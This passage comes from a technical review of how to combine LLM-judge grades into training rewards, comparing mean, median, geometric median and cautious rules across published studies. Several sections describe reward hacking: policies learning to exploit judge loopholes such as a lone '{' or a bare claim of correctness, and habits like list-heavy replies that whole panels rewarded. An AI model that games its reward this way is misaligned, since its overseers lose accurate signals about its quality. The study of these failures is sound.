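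*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) compares the variation between runs at temperature 0 with the variation between judges. Of 15 expected results in head-to-head comparisons of models, 12 held in every run of the main judge, but only 8 held for every judge tested.

### Ties and lost training signal

The median of five whole-number grades is a whole number, so similar outputs often get the same reward. Suppose a judge gives each of eight outputs a 7 on half of its calls, a 6 on a quarter and an 8 on a quarter. With the median of five grades, 65% of output pairs tie, compared with 18% with the mean. All eight rewards are equal in 16% of groups with the median and in almost none with the mean.

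GRPO gets no training signal from a group of outputs with equal rewards. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves a related result for a reward that combines a judge's score with a check of whether the policy's plan works. If the judge gives every output in the group the same score, only the check affects how they rank.

In the example, the outputs are equally good, so a tie is the right result, and the mean would give the policy noise to learn from. The picture is less clear when outputs differ slightly. Suppose output A gets an 8 on 30% of calls, a 7 on 50% and a 6 on 20%, while B gets an 8 on 20% and a 6 on 30%. Comparing five calls for each gives roughly these results:

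| Rule | A ahead | Tie | B ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 59% | 16% | 25% |
| Median | 28% | 63% | 9% |

When the median gives the two outputs different scores, it ranks them correctly about three times as often as incorrectly, slightly better than the mean. But it gives them different scores in only a little more than a third of comparisons, so the policy learns about the difference less often.

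Ties are common even before a median adds more. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* reports tie rates for policies trained on medical and scientific questions, where the judge marked each point of a rubric true or false. During the first 80 training steps, 26% to 69% of output pairs tied, and in 2.6% to 39% of groups every output got the same reward, depending on the policy, the judge and the form of its reply. Asking the judge to assess all points in one call raised the tie rate in seven of eight settings. In the worst case, the tie rate rose from 26% to 64%, and the share of groups with equal rewards rose from 2.6% to 34%.

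When the judge instead graded each point from 0 to 10, the tie rate fell in all eight settings. The trained policies scored higher in 10 of 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight with the more capable judge, even though the finer grades were not consistently more accurate. This suggests that a policy can benefit from distinctions that a coarse reward discards. That counts against the median, but the study did not test medians of repeated calls.

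A developer can avoid most ties by using the mean, or by computing the average grade from the judge's token probabilities, as Liu and colleagues do. The median of such continuous grades would also avoid ties, but one call already gives the average over the judge's possible grades, so repeating the call and taking the median adds little unless the judge's reasoning changes between calls.

### Which flaw a policy finds first

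Whether the median helps depends on how often the judge accepts a flaw, but a policy can only exploit flaws that it produces. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) defines a flaw's exposure as how often the starting policy produces it, multiplied by how often the judge accepts it.

The policy was a small Qwen model learning mathematics by GRPO. The judge decided whether each answer matched the correct one. Lyu and colleagues studied 14 kinds of worthless answer that such judges sometimes accept, among them a lone "{", the words "Thought process:" and a bare claim that the answer is correct. The untrained policy produced only 19 of these in 174,760 responses, so the researchers fine-tuned it on data in which each kind made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They changed the shares between runs so that the same kind could be common in one run and rare in another.

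The policy learned to exploit a flaw in 12 of 36 training runs, which used seven judges. The first flaw it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but it had the highest acceptance rate in only 6 and was the one the policy produced most often in only 2. In six further runs with just two planted flaws, the policy always exploited the one with higher exposure first.

The timing of exploitation also depended on exposure. Each training step used 256 responses, so exposure can be expressed as the expected number of rewarded flawed responses per step. In the main runs, the model exploited no flaw with an exposure below 1.92, and doubling the exposure roughly halved the time until exploitation began. In six runs, a second flaw that the judge accepted more often than the first also spread later.

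All the exploitation happened on hard problems. The vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of early responses to these problems, compared with 61% to 67% of responses to easy ones. An accepted response therefore had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones. Several flaws with high exposure never spread on the easy problems.

Exposure gives an estimate of what a majority vote would do, which Lyu and colleagues did not test. As an illustration, suppose the policy writes one flaw in 4% of its responses and the judge accepts it on 30% of calls. Its exposure is 3.1 with one call or the mean of five, but 1.7 with a majority of five, which is below 1.92, the lowest level at which exploitation occurred. Suppose a second flaw appears in 1.2% of responses and the judge accepts it on 60% of calls. Its exposure is 1.8 with one call or the mean, but a majority vote raises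 it to 2.1, which is above 1.92.

This assumes the judge decides independently on every call. The acceptance rates in the study are shares of 471 different problems, and a rate of 30% can arise in several ways. If the judge accepts the flaw on 30% of calls for every problem, a majority of five calls accepts it 16% of the time. If it always accepts the flaw on 30% of the problems and never on the rest, the majority still accepts it 30% of the time. If the rate is 50% for half of the problems and 10% for the other half, the majority accepts it about 25% of the time.

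Five of the seven judges always chose the most likely token, so repeated calls would have returned nearly identical verdicts, and the mean or median of five would have differed little from a single verdict. The other two sampled their replies at a temperature of 0.6, but their errors may also depend more on the problem than on the call. A developer can check this before training by calling the judge several times on the same flawed answer and counting how often the verdicts differ.

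## Which rule is most accurate before any training pressure?

Researchers can test an aggregation rule without training a model. They take a set of outputs that people have already compared or graded, combine the judges' grades, and check how closely the result matches the human verdict. In these tests the mean usually beats the median, mainly because the median leaves more ties. The median and similar rules do better when researchers replace some of the grades with bad ones, but how much better depends on the kind of bad grades.

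### Reading one judge's probabilities

Wang and colleagues tested several ways to turn a judge's probabilities over grades into a choice between two outputs. Their judges were GPT-4o and three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The pairs came from two collections of human preferences, 2,985 from RewardBench and 1,132 from MT-Bench. A method earned 1 for choosing the output that people preferred, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for choosing the other one. The mean of the probabilities beat the mode in 92 of 120 combinations of judge, prompt and dataset. (The mode is the most likely grade, which is what a judge returns at temperature 0.)

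In the simplest set-up, the judge grades each output on its own from 1 to 9, without giving an explanation. For this set-up, Wang and colleagues also tested the median and two cautious rules. One is the 1st percentile, which is low if the judge has even a 1% chance of giving a low grade, so it resembles the lowest grade from about a hundred calls. The other is the mean minus the typical deviation below it. The table shows accuracy in percent.

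| Reading | GPT-4o, RewardBench | GPT-4o, MT-Bench | Llama-3.1-8B, RewardBench | Llama-3.1-8B, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | 84.0 | 80.5 | 72.2 | 71.9 |
| Median | 84.6 | 80.2 | 73.6 | 73.9 |
| 1st percentile | 84.3 | 81.0 | 76.0 | 79.2 |
| Mean | 88.0 | 83.2 | 79.3 | 81.5 |
| Mean minus downside deviation | 88.4 | 83.4 | 79.9 | 81.4 |

The table shows the median that a very large number of repeated calls would approach. It trails the mean by 3 to 8 points, and ties explain most of the gap on RewardBench. The two outputs there had the same median on 17% of pairs with GPT-4o and 29% with Llama. The mean chose the right output on 70% and 67% of those tied pairs, while a tie counts as half correct. Ties alone would give the mean a lead of about 3.4 points with GPT-4o and 4.9 with Llama, and the actual leads are 3.4 and 5.7, so the median is nearly as accurate as the mean when it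 picks a winner.

A finer scale makes ties less common but doesn't eliminate them. With grades from 1 to 99, the median tied on 9% of pairs with GPT-4o and 11% with Llama. The mean still chose correctly on 62% and 67% of those tied pairs.

Combining grades a little cautiously doesn't seem to hurt accuracy. Subtracting the downside deviation was the most accurate rule in three of the four columns, though its lead over the plain mean was never more than 0.6 points. The 1st percentile was more accurate than the median in three columns but 2 to 4 points less accurate than the mean in all of them.

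The mean can help only if the judge's probabilities have some spread. When judges graded RewardBench outputs one at a time, leaving out the written explanation raised the mean's accuracy by 6.5 points on average and the mode's by 1.4. However, Wang and colleagues used only one explanation per output, the one the judge was most likely to write. Averaging grades that follow several different explanations might work better, but they didn't test this.

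### Averaging eight calls

Lail and Markham averaged grades from separate calls to the judge. On each of 1,753 examples from RewardBench 2, the judge had to give the best of four outputs the highest mean grade. They also tested a cheaper change, adding one sentence to the prompt about what matters for that type of question. For mathematics, they told the judge to focus on whether the steps are valid and the final answer is right. The table shows GPT-5.4's accuracy in percent.

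| Prompt | One call | Mean of eight calls |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 71.7 | 81.5 |
| With the added sentence | 74.7 | 83.6 |

Most of the improvement comes from averaging. With the standard prompt, averaging eight calls raises accuracy by 9.8 points. Adding the sentence raises it by 3.0 points with a single call and by 2.1 when eight are averaged. The sentence costs almost nothing, while eight calls cost about five times as much as one. With one call, the sentence helped most in mathematics, where accuracy rose by 12 points.

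The first three calls provide most of the gain from averaging. This is consistent with independent noise, where averaging three calls would reduce the standard deviation about two thirds as much as averaging eight. Smaller judges gained more from eight calls, with increases of 14.4 points for GPT-5.4 mini and 19.1 for GPT-5.4 nano.

Lail and Markham also tried showing the judge a graded example. This improved results by one to two points with a single call but not with eight, so the example probably reduced the same variation between calls that averaging reduces. The added sentence kept most of its benefit with eight calls, which suggests that it changes the judge's expected grade and not just the noise around it.

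The 9.8-point gain comes partly from this test counting every tie as a mistake. The tie rate fell from 20.4% with one call to 4.5% with eight. If that is the share of examples without a single winner, the judge chose a wrong output outright in 7.9% of examples with one call and in 14.0% with eight. On balance, averaging turned 15.9 points of ties into 9.8 points of right choices and 6.1 points of wrong ones. If every tie had been between the right output and one other, and had earned half credit, eight calls would have raised accuracy by only about two points.

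Breaking ties is still useful in training. Lail and Markham's main results use only the mean. The median would leave more ties, and their scoring would count each tie as an error.

### The geometric median

In both of these tests the judges mostly worked as intended. Acharya and colleagues studied panels in which some grades are badly wrong, and recommend the geometric median for them. This rule, introduced in the first section, treats each judge's grades of several qualities as one point and picks the point $z$ with the smallest total distance to the judges' points $y_1, \dots, y_N$:

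$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert z - y_i \rVert$$

No formula gives this point directly for two or more qualities, so Acharya and colleagues use a method called the Weiszfeld iteration:

1. Start at the mean of the judges' points.
2. Give each judge a weight of 1 divided by its distance from the current position, so a judge twice as far away counts half as much. A small lower limit on the distance prevents division by zero.
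3. Move to the weighted mean, and repeat until the position stops changing.

Suppose three judges grade accuracy and clarity from 0 to 10. Two honest judges give (7, 5) and (5, 7), and a fooled judge gives (10, 10). The mean is 7.33 for both qualities. The iteration moves from there to 6.95, 6.74 and 6.64, and settles at 6.58. Taking the median of each quality separately gives 7 and 7, a pair that no judge gave. The honest judges' average is 6 for both qualities, so in this example the geometric median comes closest. (The example is a calculation made for illustration.)

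Acharya and colleagues rely on a known theorem about how far bad grades can push this point. If more than half of the judges lie within a distance $r$ of the truth, and $\alpha$ is the share that may lie anywhere, the geometric median is at most

$$\frac{1-\alpha}{\sqrt{1-2\alpha}} \, r$$

from the truth. With two good judges out of three, that is $1.15r$, whatever the third judge does. The theorem offers no protection if most of the judges are wrong.

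Acharya and colleagues considered two rival rules. The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each quality separately, so it doesn't account for whether a judge's grades make sense together. Their version of the trimmed mean drops the points furthest from the average, and works well only if the designer knows roughly what share to drop. They tested it only in a simulation, where 30% of the grades were corrupt and the rule dropped 15%, so its poor result was predictable.

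### Tests with corrupted grades

For the main experiments, Acharya and colleagues collected grades from 13 open-weight judges with between 4 billion and 675 billion parameters, and formed four panels of three. They used three benchmarks:

- HelpSteer 2 has 1,000 outputs that trained annotators graded from 0 to 4 on five qualities.
- UltraFeedback has 1,000 outputs with reference grades from GPT-4 on four qualities.
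- HelpSteer 3 has human preferences between two outputs, which they turned into a single number from −4 to 4, so the geometric median is just the ordinary median there.

They then gave each judge's grades of each output an independent chance, between 0% and 50%, of being replaced. The table shows the four kinds of replacement and the resulting root-mean-square error, which measures the typical distance from the reference grades and gives large misses extra weight.

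| Replacement | Failure it imitates | Mean compared with geometric median |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | Unreadable reply or refusal | Within 0.3 of each other at every rate |
| Reversed grades | Judge that prefers bad outputs | Within 0.3 of each other at every rate |
| Each quality 0 or the maximum, at random | Judge that confuses qualities | 1.45 against 1.18 (HelpSteer 2, 30% replaced) |
| Numbers far outside the scale | Parser that reads the wrong number | 4,951 against 9.2 (HelpSteer 2, 40% replaced) |

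The last row doesn't settle which rule is better, because a grade with an error of 9.2 is useless on a scale from 0 to 4. When 40% of the grades are bad, at least two of the three judges fail on 35% of outputs, and no median can correct for that many bad grades. A range check would prevent these errors under both rules. The coordinate-wise median did about as well as the geometric median here, except when the replacement grades were random extremes, where it did worse.

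The third row is the best evidence for the geometric median, since its grades stay within the scale and the error still falls by 19%. The three judges in that row have 38 billion parameters in total. Their geometric median beat the largest single judge, which had an error of 1.55 with the same share of its grades replaced, but so did their mean.

The first row imitates the one failure that Acharya and colleagues measured in practice, and there the choice of rule made little difference. A calculation suggests why. Suppose three judges agree on the right grade and each grade independently turns into a zero with probability $r$. A single zero lowers the mean by a third and leaves the median unchanged, but two or more zeros reduce the median to zero. The median therefore has the smaller root-mean-square error only if $r$ is below one in six.

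Natural failure rates are well below that level for most judges. The average rates given earlier were 0.59% on HelpSteer 2 and 3.38% on HelpSteer 3, and UltraFeedback had no failures. At 3.38%, by the same calculation, the error for an output that deserves a 3 is about 0.17 under the median and 0.33 under the mean. So the median helps at realistic failure rates, but calling the judge again after an unreadable reply, as Lail and Markham did, fixes the problem under any rule.

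The theoretical case against the mean is similarly limited because, as the first section explained, the mean's error is unbounded only if bad grades can lie outside the scale. On a scale from 0 to 4, a failure rate of 3.38% shifts the mean by at most 0.14 points on average.

### When the errors are only noise

As a control, Acharya and colleagues replaced grades with the reference grade plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The mean was slightly more accurate than both medians, as statistical theory predicts. With no grades replaced, the geometric median's error was typically about 1% higher than the mean's, and at most 6.4%.

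In the control, all three rules unexpectedly became more accurate as the share of noisy replacements grew, so a grade that missed the truth by 0.8 points in a random direction was better than a real judge's grade. Real judges' errors must be larger than that or more systematic. Some were clearly systematic. On UltraFeedback, three Claude judges graded truthfulness 0.5 to 0.8 points lower than GPT-4 had, while several small models graded it higher by a similar amount. The synthetic corruption doesn't reproduce such consistent biases, and Acharya and colleagues call a large test on naturally occurring failures the most important next step.

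Larger panels helped only up to a point. The geometric median's error fell sharply between one judge and three, and a fourth judge added little. Acharya and colleagues explain this by the correlation $\gamma$ between judges. With $N$ judges, averaging reduces noise only as much as it would with

$$\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\gamma}$$

independent ones. On HelpSteer 2 the average correlation was 0.49, which puts the limit at about two independent judges however large the panel becomes. That is probably too pessimistic, because they measured the correlation between grades, and good judges' grades should rise and fall together when outputs differ in quality. The formula requires the correlation between their errors.

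### How often the choice changes a score

In *DLawBench*, replacing the median with the mean would move 50.3% of the scores for whether the model asked the client the right questions by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. It would do the same to 51.3% of the scores for whether the model's memo dealt with the right legal issues, and to between 26% and 31% of the scores on the other measures. The comparison covers 168,383 sets of three judges' scores.

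For three grades $l \le m \le h$, the mean minus the median is $(l + h - 2m)/3$. The mean and median are equal exactly when the middle grade is halfway between the other two, no matter how far apart the grades are. They differ most when two grades are at one end of the scale and the third is at the other.

The average change in the benchmark's main score for legal reasoning was 0.038. On the leaderboard, the models ranked eighth to tenth are within 0.01 of each other on that score. The leaderboard averages hundreds of consultations, so changes in single consultations partly cancel and the ranking may be fairly stable. GRPO turns each output's reward into an update for that output, so the changes have much less chance to cancel. The comparison measures how far apart the two rules are, but doesn't show which is closer to an expert's grade.

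### Medians of numbers that belong together

Taking medians separately can go wrong even when the judges agree. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, used four AI judges as referees in a wargame about an AI security incident. For each of 378 actions, a judge set a difficulty and a modifier. The action succeeded if the roll of a 20-sided die plus the modifier reached the difficulty. For one action, the judges gave these rulings:

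| Judge | Difficulty | Modifier | Roll needed | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14 | 3 | 11 | 50% |
| Second | 11 | 3 | 8 | 65% |
| Third | 17 | 9 | 8 | 65% |
| Fourth | 12 | 6 | 6 | 75% |

The second and third judges give exactly the same chance of success, even though the difficulties look far apart. The median difficulty is 13 and the median modifier is 4.5, a pair no judge gave. That pair requires a roll of at least 9, which has a 60% chance, while the median of the four judges' chances of success is 65%.

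The two methods gave different difficulties on 307 of the game's 378 actions, with an average difference of 1.98 and a maximum of 7. Epstein doesn't report how many actions would have succeeded or failed as a result. The remedy was to work out each judge's chance of success first and then take the median of those chances, much like taking the median of overall grades in the earlier rubric example. The mean again avoids the problem when the parts simply add up, giving a required roll of 8.25 in either order.

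Epstein also found that disagreement among the judges didn't predict which rulings were easiest to overturn. The gap between the most and the least generous judge had a correlation of only 0.02 with whether the panel's outcome differed from the rulebook's. The game has no correct answers, so this result doesn't measure accuracy. Lail and Markham's test does have correct answers, and the variance of a smaller judge's repeated grades was only weakly correlated with correctness (−0.13). A rule that subtracts the standard deviation from the mean assumes that disagreement is a sign of error, so it may often penalize outputs that the judges graded correctly on average.

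### No rule wins on every task

The rules so far treat all judges alike. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that learns from human grades how much weight to give each judge on each output. For each possible grade, the method takes a weighted geometric mean of the probabilities the judges assign to it, then computes the average grade from the resulting probabilities.

Combining grades this way lets a single judge almost veto a grade. Suppose two judges each give a probability of 60% to an 8 and 40% to a 5, while a third gives 0.1% to the 8 and the rest to the 5. Ordinary averaging gives the 8 a probability of 40%, for an average grade of 6.2. The geometric mean with equal weights gives it about 12%, for an average grade of 5.35. The learned weights can reduce this effect if the third judge is often wrong on outputs of that kind.

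The panel had six small open models, and the tests covered summaries, dialogue, reasoning and translation. The table shows how closely each method's ranking of outputs matched people's rankings, averaged over ten combinations of dataset and scale. A score of 1 would mean perfect agreement.

| Method | Rank correlation with human grades |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.304 |
| Fixed weights that allow for correlated errors | 0.341 |
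| Best single judge for each test | 0.341 |
| Learned weights for each output | 0.383 |

Six judges weighted equally did worse than the best single judge, although a developer wouldn't know in advance which judge is best. The learned weights beat equal weights by a statistically clear margin, but their leads over the other two methods in these ten tests could be chance. Across these ten tests and six more, the learned weights beat the best single judge in 12 of 16.

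Liu, James and colleagues conclude that the best method depends on the task and the panel, and recommend choosing it with a separate set of human-graded examples. Each of the five grading scales they tried, from 1–3 to 1–100, was also the best for at least one combination of judge and dataset. A method chosen with human-graded examples fits the outputs in that set, but a policy in training soon writes different ones.

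### Accuracy on average and errors under search

A policy can learn to exploit a flaw that is too rare to noticeably change a benchmark score. In the experiments by Lyu and colleagues described in the previous section, policies exploited flaws that initially earned a reward in about two of every 256 responses, or 0.75%. A flaw present in 0.75% of a benchmark's pairs would lower accuracy by at most 0.75 points. The mean's accuracy in Wang and colleagues' test, 88% on 2,985 pairs, has a margin of error of about 1.2 points, so a drop that small could easily go unnoticed.

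Corrupting grades at random doesn't close this gap. In Acharya and colleagues' experiments, each judge failed independently and on arbitrary outputs. A policy that has found a trick can use it in every output, so the same judges fail each time. The policy also benefits only from errors that raise the reward, while half of the corrupted grades in a random test may be too low.

Search can reverse which of two rules is more accurate. Suppose all outputs are equally good. Rule X has bell-shaped errors with a standard deviation of one point. Rule Y is exactly right on 99% of outputs and 4 points too high on the other 1%. On a fixed set of outputs, Y is much more accurate, with a root-mean-square error of 0.4 points against 1 for X. But if a developer keeps the highest-scoring of 256 outputs, that output's score is on average about 2.8 points too high under X and about 3.7 under Y. Training could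 widen the difference. If X's errors are fresh noise on every call, the policy can't learn to reproduce them, but it can learn to write more of whatever earns the extra 4 points under Y.

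## What happened when models were optimized against combined grades?

In experiments so far, using the mean rather than the median has made little difference to the trained model. Whether the judges make different mistakes has mattered more. Two studies from 2023 tested panels of reward models, which output a score directly, and reached different conclusions about how much cautious rules such as the minimum help. In studies from 2026, which used language model judges, the mean usually did no better than the best single judge, and the most promising results came from leaving out outputs on which the judges disagreed.

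### Five reward models and four rules

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) made the most direct comparison of the rules. They trained five copies of T5, an older Google language model, from scratch with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times to grade outputs. This gave 25 reward models per task at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters.

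Each panel had five models. Some panels used models fine-tuned from five separately pretrained copies of T5, while others used models that shared one pretrained copy and differed only in fine-tuning. Eisenstein and colleagues combined the five scores in four ways, using the mean, the median, the minimum, and the mean minus the standard deviation.

They first tested best-of-n selection, with 64 outputs per prompt for summaries of Reddit posts and 32 for replies by a chat assistant. A larger reward model, trained on the same human preferences, compared each selected output with one from the starting policy. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which the larger model preferred the selected output, when the panel members had 3 billion parameters.

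| Rule | Summaries, separate pretraining | Summaries, shared pretraining | Replies, separate pretraining | Replies, shared pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 90.0 | 87.3 | 81.6 | 80.5 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 89.5 | 87.2 | 79.7 | 78.8 |
| Median | 88.9 | 86.7 | 79.8 | 79.0 |
| Minimum | 88.3 | 86.8 | 79.2 | 78.8 |
| Average single reward model | 85.3 | 85.3 | 77.9 | 77.9 |

Every rule beat the average single reward model, and the mean did best in all four columns. The mean also got a higher average score from the larger model than the median did in all 12 combinations of task, size and kind of panel, but their win rates never differed by more than 1.8 points. The median's greater noise could explain such a gap. The minimum came last in all six comparisons on assistant replies. Cautious rules did slightly better than the mean only when smaller reward models graded summaries.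 With the smallest separately pretrained reward models, the minimum reached 72.7% and the mean 72.1%.

On summaries, separate pretraining added 2.7 points when grades were averaged, more than any change in how the grades were combined, because reward models with shared pretraining make many of the same mistakes. All 25 reward models of a given size were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. But when two 3-billion-parameter models each picked the best of 16 summaries, they chose the same one 40% of the time if they had separate pretraining and 57% of the time if they shared it.

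On average, a reward model gave 2.88 to the summary it scored highest out of 64. Other models with the same pretraining gave that summary 2.63, and models with different pretraining gave it 2.35. If 2.35 is closest to the truth, the other models with the same pretraining shared about half of the overrating, and no way of combining their scores could have removed that half.

### The same rules in reinforcement learning

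Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further from its starting point than best-of-n selection did. Eisenstein and colleagues used PPO, which predates GRPO, with a KL penalty to keep the policy close to the starting model. The table shows the average score that the larger reward model gave the summaries under the weakest penalty they tried. They didn't report reinforcement learning results for the minimum.

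| Panel members | Mean | Median | Average single reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, separate pretraining | 2.37 | 2.43 | 1.73 |
| 3 billion parameters, shared pretraining | 2.36 | 2.21 | 1.73 |
| 770 million parameters, separate pretraining | 2.04 | 2.01 | 1.43 |
| 770 million parameters, shared pretraining | 1.56 | 1.48 | 1.43 |
| 220 million parameters, separate pretraining | −0.82 | −0.87 | −1.78 |
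| 220 million parameters, shared pretraining | −1.31 | −1.94 | −1.78 |

Across both tasks and all penalty strengths, the mean scored higher in 43 of 68 settings and the median in 24, with one tie, according to a count from the published figures. This suggests that the median has no large advantage, but it doesn't show that the mean is better, because the figures have no error bars and the same penalty can let the policy move further under one rule than under another.

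Optimizing too far against the smallest reward models lowered scores. With separate pretraining, weakening the penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 lowered the score from −0.34 to −0.82 under the mean and from −0.32 to −0.87 under the median. With shared pretraining, the median's score fell from −0.51 to −1.94, slightly worse than the average for a single reward model. The median offers no protection when most of the reward models it combines are weak in the same way.

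These scores may also be too favourable, because the larger reward model was trained on the same human preferences as the panel. Eisenstein and colleagues also used PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on those preferences, to compare outputs. Its comparisons showed more reward hacking, with win rates falling as the policy moved further from the starting model.

### Tricks that every member rewarded

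Eisenstein and colleagues also looked for specific habits that policies picked up during training. They used panels with separate pretraining and the mean, and found several habits that the panel did not prevent:

- Replies written as lists rose to about half of all assistant replies. In the human preference data, lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and so did the longest passage copied from the post.
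- News summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, which gave them fewer claims to get wrong.

They also trained policies against individual members, and the same habits appeared. Policies trained against three of the five members had a list share near 50%, so the median would probably not have prevented the lists either. Every member's policy wrote shorter news summaries, so even the minimum would probably have rewarded the shorter summaries.

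Their explanation is that reward models disagree about outputs that resemble close calls in their training data, but can agree confidently about outputs far from anything in it. Training moves the policy towards these outputs. When the reward models agree on them, a rule that treats agreement as a sign of accuracy does not detect that the grades may be wrong.

### Why medians and minimums need a shared zero point

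Reward models trained on preferences have a further problem that affects the median and the minimum but not the mean. Their training uses only the difference between two scores. The model assigns output $y_2$ a probability of beating $y_1$ equal to

$$\sigma\big(r(x, y_2) - r(x, y_1)\big)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Adding 10 to both scores changes nothing, so each reward model can settle on its own zero point for each prompt.

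Suppose three reward models score two outputs as follows. (The numbers are invented for illustration.)

| | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|
| First reward model | 0 | 1 |
| Second reward model | 13 | 10 |
| Third reward model | −7 | −10 |
| Mean | 2 | 0.33 |
| Median | 0 | 1 |
| Minimum | −7 | −10 |

Two of the three reward models score A 3 points higher than B, and the first scores B 1 point higher than A. The median still ranks B first, because the first model's score is always the middle one. The minimum is always the third model's score, so neither rule combines the three scores. The models' different zero points don't affect the ranking under the mean, because they add the same amount to both outputs.

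Eisenstein and colleagues warn that medians and minimums are meaningless when the reward models are trained on comparisons between pairs of outputs. They fixed this by adding a small term to the training objective that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. Reward models trained on separate grades for individual outputs don't need the fix.

Although language model judges receive the same written scale, if one is consistently two points stricter than the others, it gives the lowest grade to most outputs and largely determines the minimum. A developer could reduce this effect by subtracting each judge's average grade for the group before taking a median or a minimum.

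### When caution beat the mean

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, found a larger benefit from cautious rules. They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human opinion. It labelled pairs of outputs, and five much smaller reward models learned from the labels. In the main tests, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators. The 7-billion-parameter model also scored the results, so the researchers could measure "true" quality throughout.

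They compared the mean, the minimum (which they call worst-case optimization) and a penalty based on the variance of the scores:

$$R = \text{mean} - \lambda \times \text{variance}$$

Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so this rule penalizes one large disagreement much more than several small ones. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the grades 10, 10, 6, 6, 6 score 5.68 and the grades 9, 9, 9, 9, 1 score 2.28. Both are well below the score of 7 for an output that gets a 7 from all five judges.

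Coste and colleagues selected the best of up to 12,500 outputs per prompt, compared with 64 in the other study. With flipped labels, selecting by the mean eventually gave worse outputs as the number of outputs grew, but selecting by the minimum or with the variance penalty did not. The table shows the percentage of final outputs that beat those from a single reward model when 25% of the labels were wrong.

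| Search and size of reward models | Mean | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 12,500, 7 million parameters | 57.7 | 61.3 |
| Best of 12,500, 44 million parameters | 57.8 | 58.2 |
| Best of 12,500, 1.3 billion parameters | 72.3 | 73.8 |
| PPO, 7 million parameters | 50.8 | 59.0 |
| PPO, 1.3 billion parameters | 56.2 | 63.1 |

Taking the minimum grade scored 58.3% in the second row and 57.9% in the fourth, about as well as the variance penalty. These two cautious methods made only a small difference in best-of-n selection but added 7 to 8 points in PPO, where the policy can learn to produce more of whatever the panel overrates.

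When a policy trained on the mean of five reward models with flipped labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5 times. With a mild variance penalty ($\lambda = 0.1$), it grew by about 20%. The policy trained on the mean was therefore moving towards outputs that some reward models scored much higher than others did.

With PPO, each cautious rule prevented a decline in true quality only when Coste and colleagues added a KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2 to prevent the decline, and that larger penalty also prevented much of the improvement.

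Differences between the two studies could explain their results. One used flipped labels and very small reward models, which make individual errors larger, and a much wider search, which finds more of them. Cautious rules work against errors that differ between members. Eisenstein and colleagues used real human preferences, found errors that all members shared, and reached a more negative conclusion about panels.

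The minimum is still in use. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies it to a method that learns from pairs of outputs without a separate reward model. The paper treats several trained models as independent estimates of the true reward and optimizes the lowest estimate.

### One small judge against a panel of five

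In *EVOLM*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2026) tested combined grades from language model judges. They trained one model both to answer questions (as the policy) and to write a list of criteria for each question (as the rubric writer). A small judge grades answers against that list. The rubric writer gets more reward when its criteria lead the judge to grade a better answer above a worse one. To get such pairs without human labels, the researchers treated the model's recent answers as better than those from earlier in training.

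The standard version had one judge with 1.7 billion parameters. A separate comparison used a panel of that judge and four others with between 1 and 4 billion parameters. The table shows, in percent, the trained policy's average score on 12 benchmarks and the accuracy of the finished rubrics on the RewardBench 2 test from the previous section.

| Judges and rule | Policy | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 69.3 | 46.0 |
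| Five judges, mean score | 67.3 | 37.9 |
| Five judges, majority vote | 66.2 | 42.7 |
| Five judges, share of votes minus a penalty for disagreement | 67.7 | 45.7 |
| Five judges, mean gap between better and worse answer | 66.4 | 46.2 |
| Five judges, mean gap plus a bonus for agreement | 66.2 | 45.1 |

Training on the single judge's grades produced a better policy than training on any of the five combinations. Li, Xin and colleagues think the extra judges used the scale differently, which blurred the differences between answers. This can happen with the mean because a judge whose grades vary more than the others' has more influence on the result.

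However, 69.3% may overstate what a single judge can usually achieve. The researchers also trained policies with single judges of five other sizes, and those policies scored between 66.5% and 69.0%. The judge that produced the 66.5% score was also on the panel, so training on the mean of the five judges gave a result between those from training on two of its members alone. Two of the 12 benchmarks accounted for more than two thirds of the mean's shortfall. Changing unrelated settings, such as how often training switched between the two jobs, also moved the average score by one or two points.

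The comparison is also weaker evidence about grading answers than it first appears, because Li, Xin and colleagues define the combined scores as the reward for the rubric writer. The experiment therefore tests rules for training the rubric writer at least as much as rules for rewarding the policy.

The study also supports the earlier point that accuracy on fixed outputs can mislead. Training against a reward model that scored 86.4% on RewardBench 2 produced the weakest policy in the main comparison, with an average of 59.7%. The rubrics with the small judge scored only 46.0% on RewardBench 2, but training against them produced a policy almost 10 points better.

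### The median of repeated grades

No published experiment seems to have trained a policy on the median of repeated grades from one language model judge, but the search was limited and could easily have missed one. The closest results each differ from this in an important way.

Eisenstein and colleagues took the median of scores from five different reward models. A reward model normally gives the same output the same score every time, so there was no variation between calls for the median to remove. EvoLM used a majority vote, which is a median of yes-or-no votes, but the votes came from five different judges and were used to reward the rubric writer. The majority vote led to a slightly weaker policy than the mean did (66.2% against 67.3%), even though it produced more accurate rubrics.

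In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, researchers called a judge five times on the same output and criterion, but only to measure how often its verdicts agreed. The training reward used a single verdict per criterion. Verdicts were most consistent when the judge gave no explanation, so repeated calls would have changed the reward least in that set-up.

The earlier calculations for repeated grades therefore remain untested in training.

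### Two judges with a filter

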